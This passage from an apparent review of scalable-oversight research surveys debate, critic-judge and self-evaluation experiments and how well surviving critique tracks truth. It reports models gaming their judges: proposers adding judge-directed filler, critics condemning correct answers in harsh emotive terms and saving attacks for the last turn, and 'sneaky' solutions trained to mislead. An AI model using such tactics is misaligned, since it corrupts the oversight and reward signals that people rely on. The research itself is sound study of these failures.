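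The judges also differed in how they used the critique. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict, and recorded how often it worked through the problem for itself. On code, the gpt-oss judge did so 67 per cent of the time when it saw only the answer, but 16 per cent of the time when it also saw a critique. It usually summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Judges in the successful pairings worked through the problem 91 to 100 per cent of the time when they saw a critique.

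Working through the problem didn't make judges independent of the critic, though. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, the share of cases it classified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit comes from the judge "rubber stamping" a better classifier. The cases that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too, which may explain part of the drop. The critic and judge also came from the same model family, so they may be more likely to share mistakes.

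Julian Michael objected in a comment on the update that the procedure isn't really adversarial, since the critic may agree with the proposer. He also worried that macro-F1 favours debate because it gives higher scores to judges whose verdicts are more evenly mixed. Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results with balanced accuracy, which averages the judge's success rates on correct and incorrect answers, so guessing scores 50 per cent whatever the mix of verdicts. The five successful pairings still gained 6 to 14 points. Michael's first objection still holds, because a critic that can choose its side has no reason to attack a true answer. These results therefore provide little evidence about how judges cope with a critic that is trying to win.

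*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, by Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), also found that the judge's success rate rose with its general ability. The debates used models of different strengths and questions about common misconceptions. As the debaters became more capable, their success rate stayed about the same, presumably because each faced a stronger opponent.

### Judges who already have an opinion

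Most judges in the story experiments had no opinion before the debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied judges who already had one. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments. One topic was supersonic airliners. Someone who believes that none ever flew is likely to get related questions wrong too.

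Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the opposing statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. In total, 507 people took part across five versions of the experiment, and about half of them began with a false general belief about the topic.

In the main debate group, the share of human judges who were right rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In the consultancy group, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The rise after debate was statistically significant, but it started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so accuracy would have risen to about 50 per cent even if the debates had only confused the judges into answering at random. With about 90 judges in the group, guessing would produce a final score of 57.6 per cent or higher about one time in eleven.

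Another group provides stronger evidence that people learned something. About 130 people read a debate individually, and their accuracy rose from 52 to 63 per cent. That increase wasn't statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, but guessing would produce a score of 63 per cent or higher less than 1 per cent of the time. Discussing the debate with others afterwards didn't help, and accuracy ended at 62 per cent.

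The next table compares the people in the main debate group with model judges that had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | no |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | no |
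| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | no |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | yes |

Every model except the small Gemma finished well ahead of people, although the paper's title could give the impression that people are better judges. People did improve more, probably because most of the models already knew the relevant facts and had fewer mistakes to correct. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge, because a judge of similar ability gains little and a much weaker one can't evaluate the arguments.

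Carro and colleagues also instructed the models acting as judges to hold a true or false general belief. The same arguments moved Claude Sonnet 4 further in the direction it already leaned. Its accuracy fell from 13 to 8 per cent after debate when it held a false belief, and rose from 91 to 93 per cent when it held a true one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 4 to 20 per cent. The judges were told to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if they had good reason to, so some of their resistance to correction may have come from following instructions.

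Even so, 42 per cent of the people in the main group chose the false statement after a capable model had argued for the true one. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* by Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) is about debate in which the debaters don't have to narrow their dispute to a claim that the judge can check. Carro's judges had to decide which of two confident accounts of an unfamiliar subject to believe.

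### Research that strengthens a wrong answer

People may become more confident in something false even without a debater. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. The freelancers said how likely each answer was, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

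The group with the extra guidance was right 73 per cent of the time and the other group 74 per cent. GPT-4 was right on 75 per cent of the questions, so the freelancers would have done about as well by accepting every answer without research. On average, their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after their research even when the answer was wrong. It rose less than when the answer was right, so the research had some value.

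One participant who had become more confident in a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." That would be a good reason for confidence if the research had been likely to find such reasoning. But experts who reviewed the guidance on the questions GPT-4 had got wrong thought that only 39 per cent of its suggestions would help a non-expert find the right answer. With the other suggestions, finding nothing against GPT-4's answer was weak evidence that it was right. In these cases the search produced no objection for the participant to assess.

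A smaller experiment in the same paper tested a very short form of debate. GPT-3.5 alone answered 75 per cent of a similar set of questions correctly. People who could talk to it scored 69 per cent, and people who also saw its arguments for both answers scored 73 per cent, which wasn't significantly different from the model's own score.

These results seem to conflict with a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a model did better than both the model alone and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts from the experiment's general-knowledge questions and suggest that people may have answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Someone who knows a fifth of the answers, using a model that is right on three-quarters of the others, would get 80 per cent correct this way without spotting any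 flaw in the model's reasoning.

The transcripts fit this explanation, since people who answered correctly had exchanged 4.5 messages with the model on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. But harder questions probably also led to longer conversations, so the difference doesn't show that talking to the model was useless.

Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model as the adviser in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy. Elasky and colleagues reported successes, but with models as judges rather than humans.

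### Abandoning correct answers

A judge that is easy to persuade will also reject true outputs when a critic is wrong. The clearest case in Carro's experiments is Gemma 3 4B, whose accuracy fell from 72 per cent before it read the debates to 48 per cent afterwards, roughly chance.

Carro and colleagues also measured how often models gave up a correct answer under pressure from other models. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and then discussed it. They had instructions to hold different beliefs about the topic, so one copy often disagreed with the other two. The lone dissenter changed its answer 25.8 per cent of the time when it was right and 17.7 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

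In these panels, lone dissenters kept right answers 74.2 per cent of the time and wrong ones 82.3 per cent, a likelihood ratio of 0.9. An answer that a dissenter kept was therefore slightly more likely to be wrong than a dissenter's answer before the discussion. Dissenters that were right had been more confident than those that were wrong, so low confidence doesn't explain why the right ones changed their answers more often.

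Panels of different models did better. With seven judges of mixed types, dissenters gave up 11.1 per cent of right answers and 27.8 per cent of wrong ones. This raises the likelihood ratio to 1.23, which still makes survival very weak evidence that an answer is right. The mixed panels were also given more varied instructions about the characters they should play, so the mix of models may not explain all of the improvement.

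Requiring agreement was especially harmful in panels of identical models. Panels of three Claudes that began with a majority instructed to hold the true belief fell from 93 to 82 per cent correct when they had to reach a consensus. Both people and models did better when they voted after the debate without further discussion.

### Discussion compared with a vote

Developers often use "debate" for a different procedure, in which several equal models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. There is no separate judge, and a majority vote usually decides the result. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested how much of the benefit comes from the discussion, using groups of five identical models on seven sets of questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, one model alone averaged 72.1 per cent, an immediate vote scored 76.9 per cent and the best form of discussion scored 73.8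 per cent. With Llama 3.1 8B, the three figures were 62.0, 72.4 and 69.9 per cent.

They explain this with a model in which each participant treats the others' answers like votes. Suppose a participant starts with the equivalent of six votes for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time. It then hears five answers, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right. On average, three are right and two are wrong, which brings its tally to nine to six, still 60 per cent. In a particular discussion the right answer's share of the votes could rise or fall, but its expected value stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*.

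An immediate vote does better than one held after discussion because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If five participants each independently have a 60 per cent chance of choosing the right one of two answers, the majority is right about 68 per cent of the time. Discussion makes their answers more alike, so fewer mistakes cancel out in a later vote.

On simple arithmetic, five Qwen models scored 99 per cent when they voted immediately and 67 per cent after five rounds in which each read all the others' answers. A single Qwen model averaged 81 per cent. If the discussion had only removed the benefit of voting, the group would have scored about 81 per cent, so the discussion probably also turned some right answers into wrong ones.

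The argument assumes that participants count answers and ignore the reasons for them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) add reasons to the calculation in *Learning from Self-Debate*. Suppose the participant above also examines the arguments, which adds five votes to its tally. If three go to the right answer, its belief in that answer stays at 60 per cent. If its examination favours the truth and four go to the right answer, the tally becomes 13 to 7, or 65 per cent. Discussion raises expected accuracy only if participants can tell good arguments from bad ones more reliably than they could by relying on their existing beliefs. Liu and colleagues train models to do this.

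Choi and colleagues showed how much such an ability could help by using an answer key to stop participants from changing an answer once it was right. In one form of discussion with Qwen, average accuracy after five rounds rose from 71 to 83 per cent, well above the immediate vote. Nobody has an answer key in real use, but the result shows that right answers came up during discussion and the models often failed to keep them.

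These experiments used small, older models, although a larger Qwen model gave similar results on two of the question sets. Newer models can reason at length before they answer, so a fair test should give a single model as much computation as the whole group. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) made this comparison for models with up to 32 billion weights but didn't settle which approach is better.

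### Where criticism fails most often

Judges most often fail to recognise a sound objection when they can't check the point that decides the dispute. In the debates with assigned sides, someone always argued for the true answer, so in most wrong verdicts the judge didn't believe the better case. Human judges who could compare quotations were wrong 12 per cent of the time in Khan's experiment and 16 per cent in Michael's. In Carro's main debate group, where the judges had no such evidence and many began with a false belief, they were wrong 42 per cent of the time.

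When the judge is capable and can check the task, finding the error is the weaker step. In the three successful pairings on code and puzzles, the judges scored almost as well as the critics, and the critics' main fault was approving wrong answers. A better critic might therefore have helped a good deal, whereas better persuasion could have added little. Failure to state an error seems to have mattered least, but errors are unusually easy to state in these tasks.

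The good results in those pairings may overstate the judges' ability. When the critic is usually right, a judge that copies the critic's opinion gets as high a score as one that recognises sound objections. Researchers could test for copying by showing the judge many flawed solutions, each in two separate trials, once with a sound objection and once with an unsound one, and asking whether the objection identifies a real error. A judge that copies the critic would accept sound and unsound objections equally often.

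## Does survival still track truth after training against the critic?

Training changes which outputs reach the judge, and it may also change how well the judge's verdict indicates truth. Each experiment therefore has to test separately whether the proposer's outputs became more accurate and whether survival remained a good sign that an output was true. A proposer can improve while the judge makes more mistakes, because training favours true answers as long as they survive more often than false ones.

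### Early results from 2024

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first clear benefit from training models to debate. Two copies of a small Llama model argued for assigned answers to questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts from earlier debates. As the debaters learned to win, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. A model trained to persuade the same judge with no opponent went from persuading it 36 per cent of the time to 50 per cent, but the judge's accuracy didn't improve.

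By the end of training, the debaters were quoting almost twice as much of the story, while the lone persuader quoted less and repeated itself more. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the arguments to a new judge, GPT-4o. The debaters' success with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the lone persuader. The lone persuader seemed to have learned what worked on one judge.

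This is encouraging evidence for debate, but the judge may have gained little from the debaters' replies to each other. It was right 77 per cent of the time after reading debates, and 75 per cent after reading two speeches from models that hadn't seen each other's arguments. Because the debaters were assigned answers to defend, the experiment couldn't show whether debate makes a model's own answers more accurate.

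In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned reward for solutions that were correct and convincing, and in the "sneaky" role, for solutions that were incorrect and convincing. A smaller model, the verifier, judged the solutions, and the researchers retrained it each round using the known answers. Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became more accurate.

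People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones. So the training that made the verifier more robust also produced a model whose false solutions misled people more. A model trained only to be correct was still more accurate than the helpful model, but people found its solutions hard to check. Kirchner and colleagues call the helpful model's loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

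### Training without an answer key

Kenton and colleagues removed both the assigned sides and the answer key in an experiment at Google DeepMind, published in August 2026. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67 per cent of the problems alone. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker model was then supervising a stronger one. They used half of the problems for training and the other half to measure accuracy.

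| Source of the proposer's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| The judge, with no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| An answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

Adding a critic therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. That percentage is rough because the figure for training with the correct answers comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87 per cent probability that training with a critic had the higher peak accuracy, but they warn that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. Accuracy with a critic also stayed near its peak for longer, which gave more chances for a measurement to be high by luck.

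The results after accuracy peaked matter more. Without a critic, the proposer's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, but with a critic, accuracy stayed close to its highest level. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so a method that doesn't require stopping training at the right moment has a large practical advantage.

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's performance with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 if every verdict is correct and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It would be 0.69 in the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, where 90 per cent of true outputs and 20 per cent of false ones survived. The coefficient fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one. It combines false survivals and false rejections in one number, so it doesn't give the likelihood ratio, but its stability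 is good evidence that the verdicts remained informative.

The transcripts support this. Without a critic, the proposer learned to add text that was aimed at the judge and had nothing to do with the mathematics. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained such text when training was 30 per cent complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the proposer didn't develop this habit, although it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The judge also continued to work through the solutions.

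Slower training may account for part of the difference. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, to a quarter of its usual value to keep the two-player contest stable. They also used only about half of each batch to train the proposer's solutions. A proposer that changes more slowly will take longer to start exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Slower training doesn't easily explain why accuracy reached a higher peak, though. A run with no critic at the lower learning rate would help to separate the effect of slower training from that of the critic.

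Kenton and colleagues also matched proposers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The critic seemed to stop improving after about 25 per cent of the training steps, and the proposer after about 40 per cent. They saw no clear sign of the cycle the inventors of debate feared, in which honest models lose the ability to detect lies.

### The price of a balanced contest

These results depended on the word limit that kept the critic from winning almost every case. Even with a 150-word limit, the critic sometimes dominated through forceful language, although the proposer's accuracy held steady. Late in training, the critic rarely confirmed that a solution was correct. Its default instructions were to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on winning, and it ended up behaving just like a critic told to attack.

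The word limit protected a weaker judge less well. In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and allowed it fewer than fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. The critic then relied mostly on false claims about the proposer's solution, and the judge often believed them. Even so, both the judge's verdicts and the proposer's answers stayed more accurate with a critic than without one, and more accurate still when the proposer could reply to the critique. With the reply, accuracy nearly matched the level reached with the ordinary judge and a single critique.

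The proposer's reply helped even though the proposer also used heavy-handed persuasion. Kenton and colleagues say that neither player's late behaviour was what they had hoped for. With the ordinary judge, a reply made no difference, presumably because the verdicts were still accurate without it.

In a further test, the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers. Training soon overrode the instruction, since solving the problem was the easier way to win, and peak accuracy was about the same as usual. When they also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, the verdicts became less accurate, so survival tracked truth less well, but the proposer again reached about the same peak accuracy.

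### Better answers and worse verdicts

A team working at the same time as Kenton and colleagues found a much larger split between surviving critique and being correct. It trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on competition problems from the public MATH dataset, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The proposer became more accurate on new problems, and debate did better than training with the judge alone. But the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh and emotive terms. In longer debates, where the critic had two turns, it often saved its attack for the second, when the proposer could no longer respond.

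Kenton and colleagues describe this as worsening reward hacking. The judge certainly failed, but survival may still have been evidence of truth. Suppose 75 per cent of a proposer's outputs are true and a harsher critic changes the survival rates as follows.

| | Mild critic | Harsh critic |
|---|---|---|
| True outputs that survive | 90% | 30% |
| False outputs that survive | 20% | 10% |
| Verdicts that are correct | 88% | 45% |
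| Surviving outputs that are true | 93% | 90% |
| Rejected outputs that are true | 27% | 70% |

The judge with the harsh critic is wrong more than half the time, yet an output that survives is almost as likely to be true as before. The difference is that most rejected outputs are now true. True answers still survive three times as often as false ones, so training continues to favour them. This may be why the proposer in the MATH experiment kept improving. To know whether survival remained good evidence there, we would need the rate at which false solutions survived as well as the judge's overall accuracy.

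Harsh criticism causes other problems. A developer who used the critic as a filter would throw away most of the good outputs. And if the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything, true and false answers would earn the same reward and the proposer would stop learning from training.

The experiment used a single random seed, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into those for the comparison without a critic. Its accuracy gains are therefore weaker evidence than Kenton and colleagues' results. The finding about the critic's behaviour is more convincing, because the same behaviour developed, though more slowly, when the researchers used the Qwen model itself as the judge.

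### Does the critic need training?

If training makes a critic spread false objections, developers might prefer one that doesn't learn. The research group Arcadia Alignment tested this approach in 2026 without training any model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in one version, 20 replies to each critique. That came to about 52,500 model calls and about $500 per question. A weaker Qwen model then scored the results. The researchers could apply selection pressure to the proposer and the critic separately by choosing the best of n solutions or the most damaging of n critiques.

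The 28 questions covered programming, visual puzzles and proofs in Lean, and were chosen mainly because Sonnet usually got them wrong. With no critic, stronger selection made programming solutions more convincing to the judge but less accurate. On the puzzles, stronger selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic reduced the harm from selection on programming and Lean. The judge accepted fewer solutions, and the ones that selection favoured were more often correct. Using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one had no measurable effect on accuracy.

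A follow-up analysis helps explain this. Extra critiques were very useful when the researchers averaged the judge's scores over them, but mostly added little when they used only the most damaging one. An average measures how a solution fares against typical criticism. The most damaging critique may expose the real error, but it may also be the most persuasive of the false critiques.

One of the programming questions shows how closely the two can be mixed. Several branches of equal length meet at a central point, and a walker starts there and moves at random. The program has to calculate the average number of moves it takes to visit every point. The proposer guessed a formula from one example. For two branches of length 1, the formula gives 6, but the correct answer is 5, because the first move always reaches the end of one branch, and getting from there to the other end takes four moves on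 average.

A weak critique miscalculated the true answer for this case as 6 and concluded that the formula worked there. The judge gave the solution a 59 per cent chance of being correct. A stronger critique calculated 4 for the same case and claimed to have found a counterexample, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a critic successfully computing a counterexample. The formula does fail on that case, but 4 is not the true answer either, so the judge reached the right verdict by trusting a calculation it should have rejected.

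In contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that training against a fixed critic did no better than training with the judge alone, and they concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. The two results are compatible if a fixed critic works until the proposer has trained enough to find the errors it misses. Picking the best of 20 solutions applies only modest optimization pressure, and the choice on one question doesn't affect the others, whereas reinforcement learning makes a trick that works on one question more likely on all of them.

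Another finding by Kenton and colleagues suggests that such tricks carry over easily to new problems. The model did much better on its training problems than on new ones when the answer key supplied the reward, but the gap was much smaller when the judge supplied it. Pleasing a judge seems to be a more general skill than solving mathematics problems, perhaps because the judge makes the same kinds of mistake on every problem while each problem needs its own mathematics. Arcadia Alignment's method can't detect a skill that carries over between questions, so its good results with an untrained critic may not last through a long training run.

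According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. At the start of the DeepMind experiment, the model playing the critic solved slightly fewer problems than the judge, so it may not have helped much until training improved it.

### A contest in which nobody learned

In prover-estimator debate, the critic, called the estimator, gives probabilities for the parts of an argument. This is meant to stop the proposer, called the prover, from hiding flaws. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train Llama models with 1 billion weights to play both roles, using questions from long stories. Stronger models checked the final subclaims and supplied the correct labels. The estimator learned to bring its probabilities closer to those labels, and the prover earned reward for finding subclaims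 where the estimator was wrong.

Neither the estimator nor the prover improved much. The estimator's errors fluctuated with no clear downward trend, and its accuracy stayed around 60 per cent. The prover barely changed, and its average reward was usually negative. In a sample debate with a 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims drifted away from the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator put almost every probability near 50 per cent. An 8-billion-parameter model did no better after 120 training steps, which took four days.

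Guan and Hou's evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that the protocol's incentives don't translate into behaviour that models can learn, and that the failure is structural rather than a matter of scale. The prover hardly changed, so it hadn't learned to exploit the estimator, and a model that can't divide a claim into relevant parts can't be used to test a theory about how players would behave. They list the small models, the shallow debates and the absence of any test with deliberately hidden flaws among the paper's limitations. The experiment does show that the protocol is hard to get started, but it provides little evidence about whether survival would track truth once the players were competent.

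### Judge strength, difficulty, incentives and the last word

The judge's ability explains much of the disagreement. Wang (2026) measured its effect in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* by training two small Qwen models on school mathematics problems with a range of fixed judges and no critic. At the start, Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80 per cent of correct answers. The table shows the results for wrong answers from the smaller model, which had half a billion weights. The last two columns give the likelihood ratio at the start and the highest possible ratio at the end, which assumes that the judge accepted every correct answer.

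| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Ratio at the start | Highest possible ratio at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% | 5.0 | 2.1 |

After training against the weakest judge, survival no longer gave any evidence that an answer was true. With the strongest judge, it still gave some evidence, but less than half as much as before training. Average accuracy on new problems didn't rise by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 combinations of model and judge, and it fell sharply with several weak judges. Training with an answer key raised the larger model's accuracy by about 5 points but didn't clearly improve the smaller model's, so the judge may not be the reason the smaller model failed to improve.

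Kenton and colleagues say that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises. Wang's results suggest that the judge's accuracy may matter more than its lead over the model. A 3-billion-parameter judge supervising the smaller model had a bigger lead than a 7-billion-parameter judge supervising the larger one, but the proposer fooled it about three and a half times sooner. But nearly all of Wang's judges were at least as large as the models they judged, and 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations. The other experiments fit either explanation. The weakened judge at DeepMind deteriorated more than the ordinary one, and on MATH the critic took longer to mislead the stronger judge.

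The difficulty of the problems affects what the critic learns. When the proposer is usually right, most of the critic's chances to win come from attacking true answers. If 95 per cent of solutions are correct, a critic that can only refute wrong ones will win at most 5 per cent of its cases, so it has a strong incentive to learn to attack correct ones too. According to Kenton and colleagues, the Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems before training, which they think is why the researchers in that experiment limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The DeepMind problems left more real errors to find. False objections should therefore become a bigger problem as proposers improve, even if nothing else changes.

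This follows from the critic's incentive to win even when the proposer is right. The team that ran the MATH experiment suggested heavily penalizing critics when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious. Kenton and colleagues tried allowing draws, but their early attempts didn't help. Rewarding critics only for being right would require someone to know the right answer.

Speaking last helps the critic, but it can't fully explain why the MATH judge deteriorated so badly. The critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, and that judge did not deteriorate badly. The last word seems to matter most when the judge can't check the arguments. Letting the proposer reply helped DeepMind's weakened judge but not its ordinary one. In Arcadia Alignment's tests, a reply raised accuracy on programming and puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs, where the judge became more likely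 to accept wrong ones. On Lean, giving the proposer more time to think worked better than any exchange of arguments.

### Teaching a critic to be right

In some fields, developers have answer keys for older problems and could use them to train a critic before it faces new ones. Kenton and colleagues tried two ways of doing this while keeping the proposer fixed. The critic learned well when they rewarded it for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict. They suggest that the judge may be too noisy or too hard to sway. The model could evidently recognise errors, so the difficulty was in convincing the judge.

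Rewarding a critic based on known correct answers can also teach it the wrong behaviour. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained critics whose feedback a second model used to revise its answers. When they rewarded the critic for correct revised answers, it became too cautious, keeping the other model from spoiling right answers but seldom getting it to fix wrong ones. When they gave extra reward for turning wrong answers into right ones, the critic became too aggressive and risked spoiling right answers. Neither reward required the critic to know whether the original answer was correct. They solved this by first training the critic to judge whether answers were correct, then training it to give useful feedback while still rewarding correct judgements.

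Even correct judgements may rest on bad reasons. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined models that choose the better of two responses and explain their choice. When the choice was correct, the explanation was flawed about 26 per cent of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model choosing between two options is often right by luck, and rewarding it for the choice alone also rewards the bad explanation. The strong critique of the random-walk program likewise reached the right conclusion but gave a wrong figure.

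Their remedy is to give extra reward when a model's main criticisms match those of a human reviewer. This worked better than rewarding the choice alone, but human reviews are expensive, so they used a small number of human reviews to train another model to predict the extra reward. On 49 examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged whether a critique was sound 73 per cent of the time when asked directly and 92 per cent of the time when it compared the critique with a human one.

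### When survival becomes the answer key

DeepSeek went further by using survival to label its training data. To train its first proof checker, Shao and colleagues had experts score proofs of olympiad-style problems. As the proof-writing model improved, its errors became subtler and the experts took longer to find them, so the researchers automated the scoring. The checker reviews each new proof many times, and further checks test whether every reported flaw is real. If enough reviews agree on a low score and their objections hold up, the proof gets that score. If no review finds a real flaw, the proof counts as correct. The researchers send doubtful cases to experts or drop them. In the last two rounds of training, no human labelled any proofs.

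The labels contain new information, even though the process may look circular. Suppose the checker detects a certain kind of flaw in only one reading out of ten. Over 64 independent readings, it will detect the flaw at least once with probability 1 − 0.9⁶⁴, or about 99.9 per cent. Training on the resulting labels can teach the checker to detect in one reading what used to take many. The proposer then has to avoid that kind of flaw, and the checker moves on to subtler ones. Defenders of debate hope for a critic that improves in this way.

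The method can't teach the checker about flaws that the checker never notices. A proof with such a flaw passes every reading, gets the label "correct", and trains the next checker to approve similar proofs. The share of errors that no critic can catch therefore limits this kind of training, just as it limits the benefit of adding critics, and the training could even increase that share. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, which suggests that the share was small for their problems.

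Some of the evidence that the final model improved comes from its own checker, but experts also graded its work on three recent competitions and judged 20 of the 24 problems fully solved. Those proofs had all passed 64 checks, and on the other four problems the model usually identified real flaws in its own work. This is a good sign that survival still tracked truth, but four problems gave few opportunities for a false proof to survive. Even if the checks had caught all four, a checker that let through half of all false proofs would also catch all four about one time in 16.

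In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on school mathematics, using its own verdicts as the reward and fewer safeguards. After each solution, they asked the same model whether the answer was correct, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy at first rose from about 30 per cent to over 90, almost as fast as with an answer key. But when training continued, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had turned into formulaic reasoning that included claims of correctness and had little to do with the problem.

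Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the verdicts of four different models. This made the reward steadier, but accuracy still collapsed because the proposer found solutions that most of the evaluators wrongly accepted. The evidence on shared errors would predict this. By contrast, accuracy stayed stable when they showed the evaluator the correct answers to 10 per cent of the problems, and declined only slightly when they showed it the answers to 1 per cent.

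They think that the known answers anchor the evaluator's judgment of correctness. Using the logarithm of the evaluator's probability as the reward may also help. Suppose the evaluator gives a polished false answer a 99 per cent chance of being correct and a plain true one 95 per cent. The false answer then gets about 0.04 more reward. If the evaluator can see the correct answer, it might give the false one only a 0.1 per cent chance, which lowers the reward by about 6.9. If this happens for one problem in a hundred, the average loss is about 0.07 per problem, which outweighs the 0.04 gained on each of the others. If the reward were the probability itself, the average loss would be only about 0.01, and false answers would still get more reward on average.

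This also works only if the proposer can't distinguish problems with known answers from the others. In this experiment, the problems with known answers were ordinary ones from the same set, so the proposer couldn't predict when the evaluator would be able to detect a wrong answer. In research mathematics, problems with known answers are mostly older or easier than the ones people want to solve, so a capable model might learn to answer them accurately while giving merely persuasive answers to the rest.

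## What happens where an error cannot be shown in a few steps

The training experiments mostly used competition mathematics, short programs and puzzles, where a critic can often show an error by pointing to one failing input or one false line. Models also write research proofs, physics calculations, research plans and moral advice. A flaw in one of these may take days to demonstrate, and on some questions no demonstration would convince everyone. The judge then has to take more on trust, so surviving critique is usually weaker evidence that the output is true. Formal proof is the opposite case, because a computer can check every step.

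### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician can write both a theorem and its proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. The kernel rejects any proof with a gap, whereas a critic searching for errors may overlook one.

A critic can prove that a claim is false, but not that it is true. When Lean accepts a proof, by contrast, this proves that the formal statement follows from the axioms, while a rejection shows only that the attempt failed. Unless Lean has a bug or the author has added a bad axiom, no invalid proof passes, and training a model against Lean can't change that.

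The guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may not match what its author meant. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Suppose someone formalises it as "for every whole number N there is a whole number p such that, if p is greater than N, then p and p + 2 are both prime". Lean would accept a one-line proof that takes p = 0. Since 0 is never greater than N, the condition is never met, and the statement is true whether or not the conjecture is. The author should have written that p is greater than N *and* that p and p + 2 are both prime.

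People therefore still need to criticise the statement and the definitions it uses. If the statement is one line long and its definitions come from a library that many mathematicians use, this is far less work than checking the proof. It is more work if a model has also written new definitions. If a developer rewards a model for proving statements it wrote itself, training may favour statements like the faulty one about twin primes.

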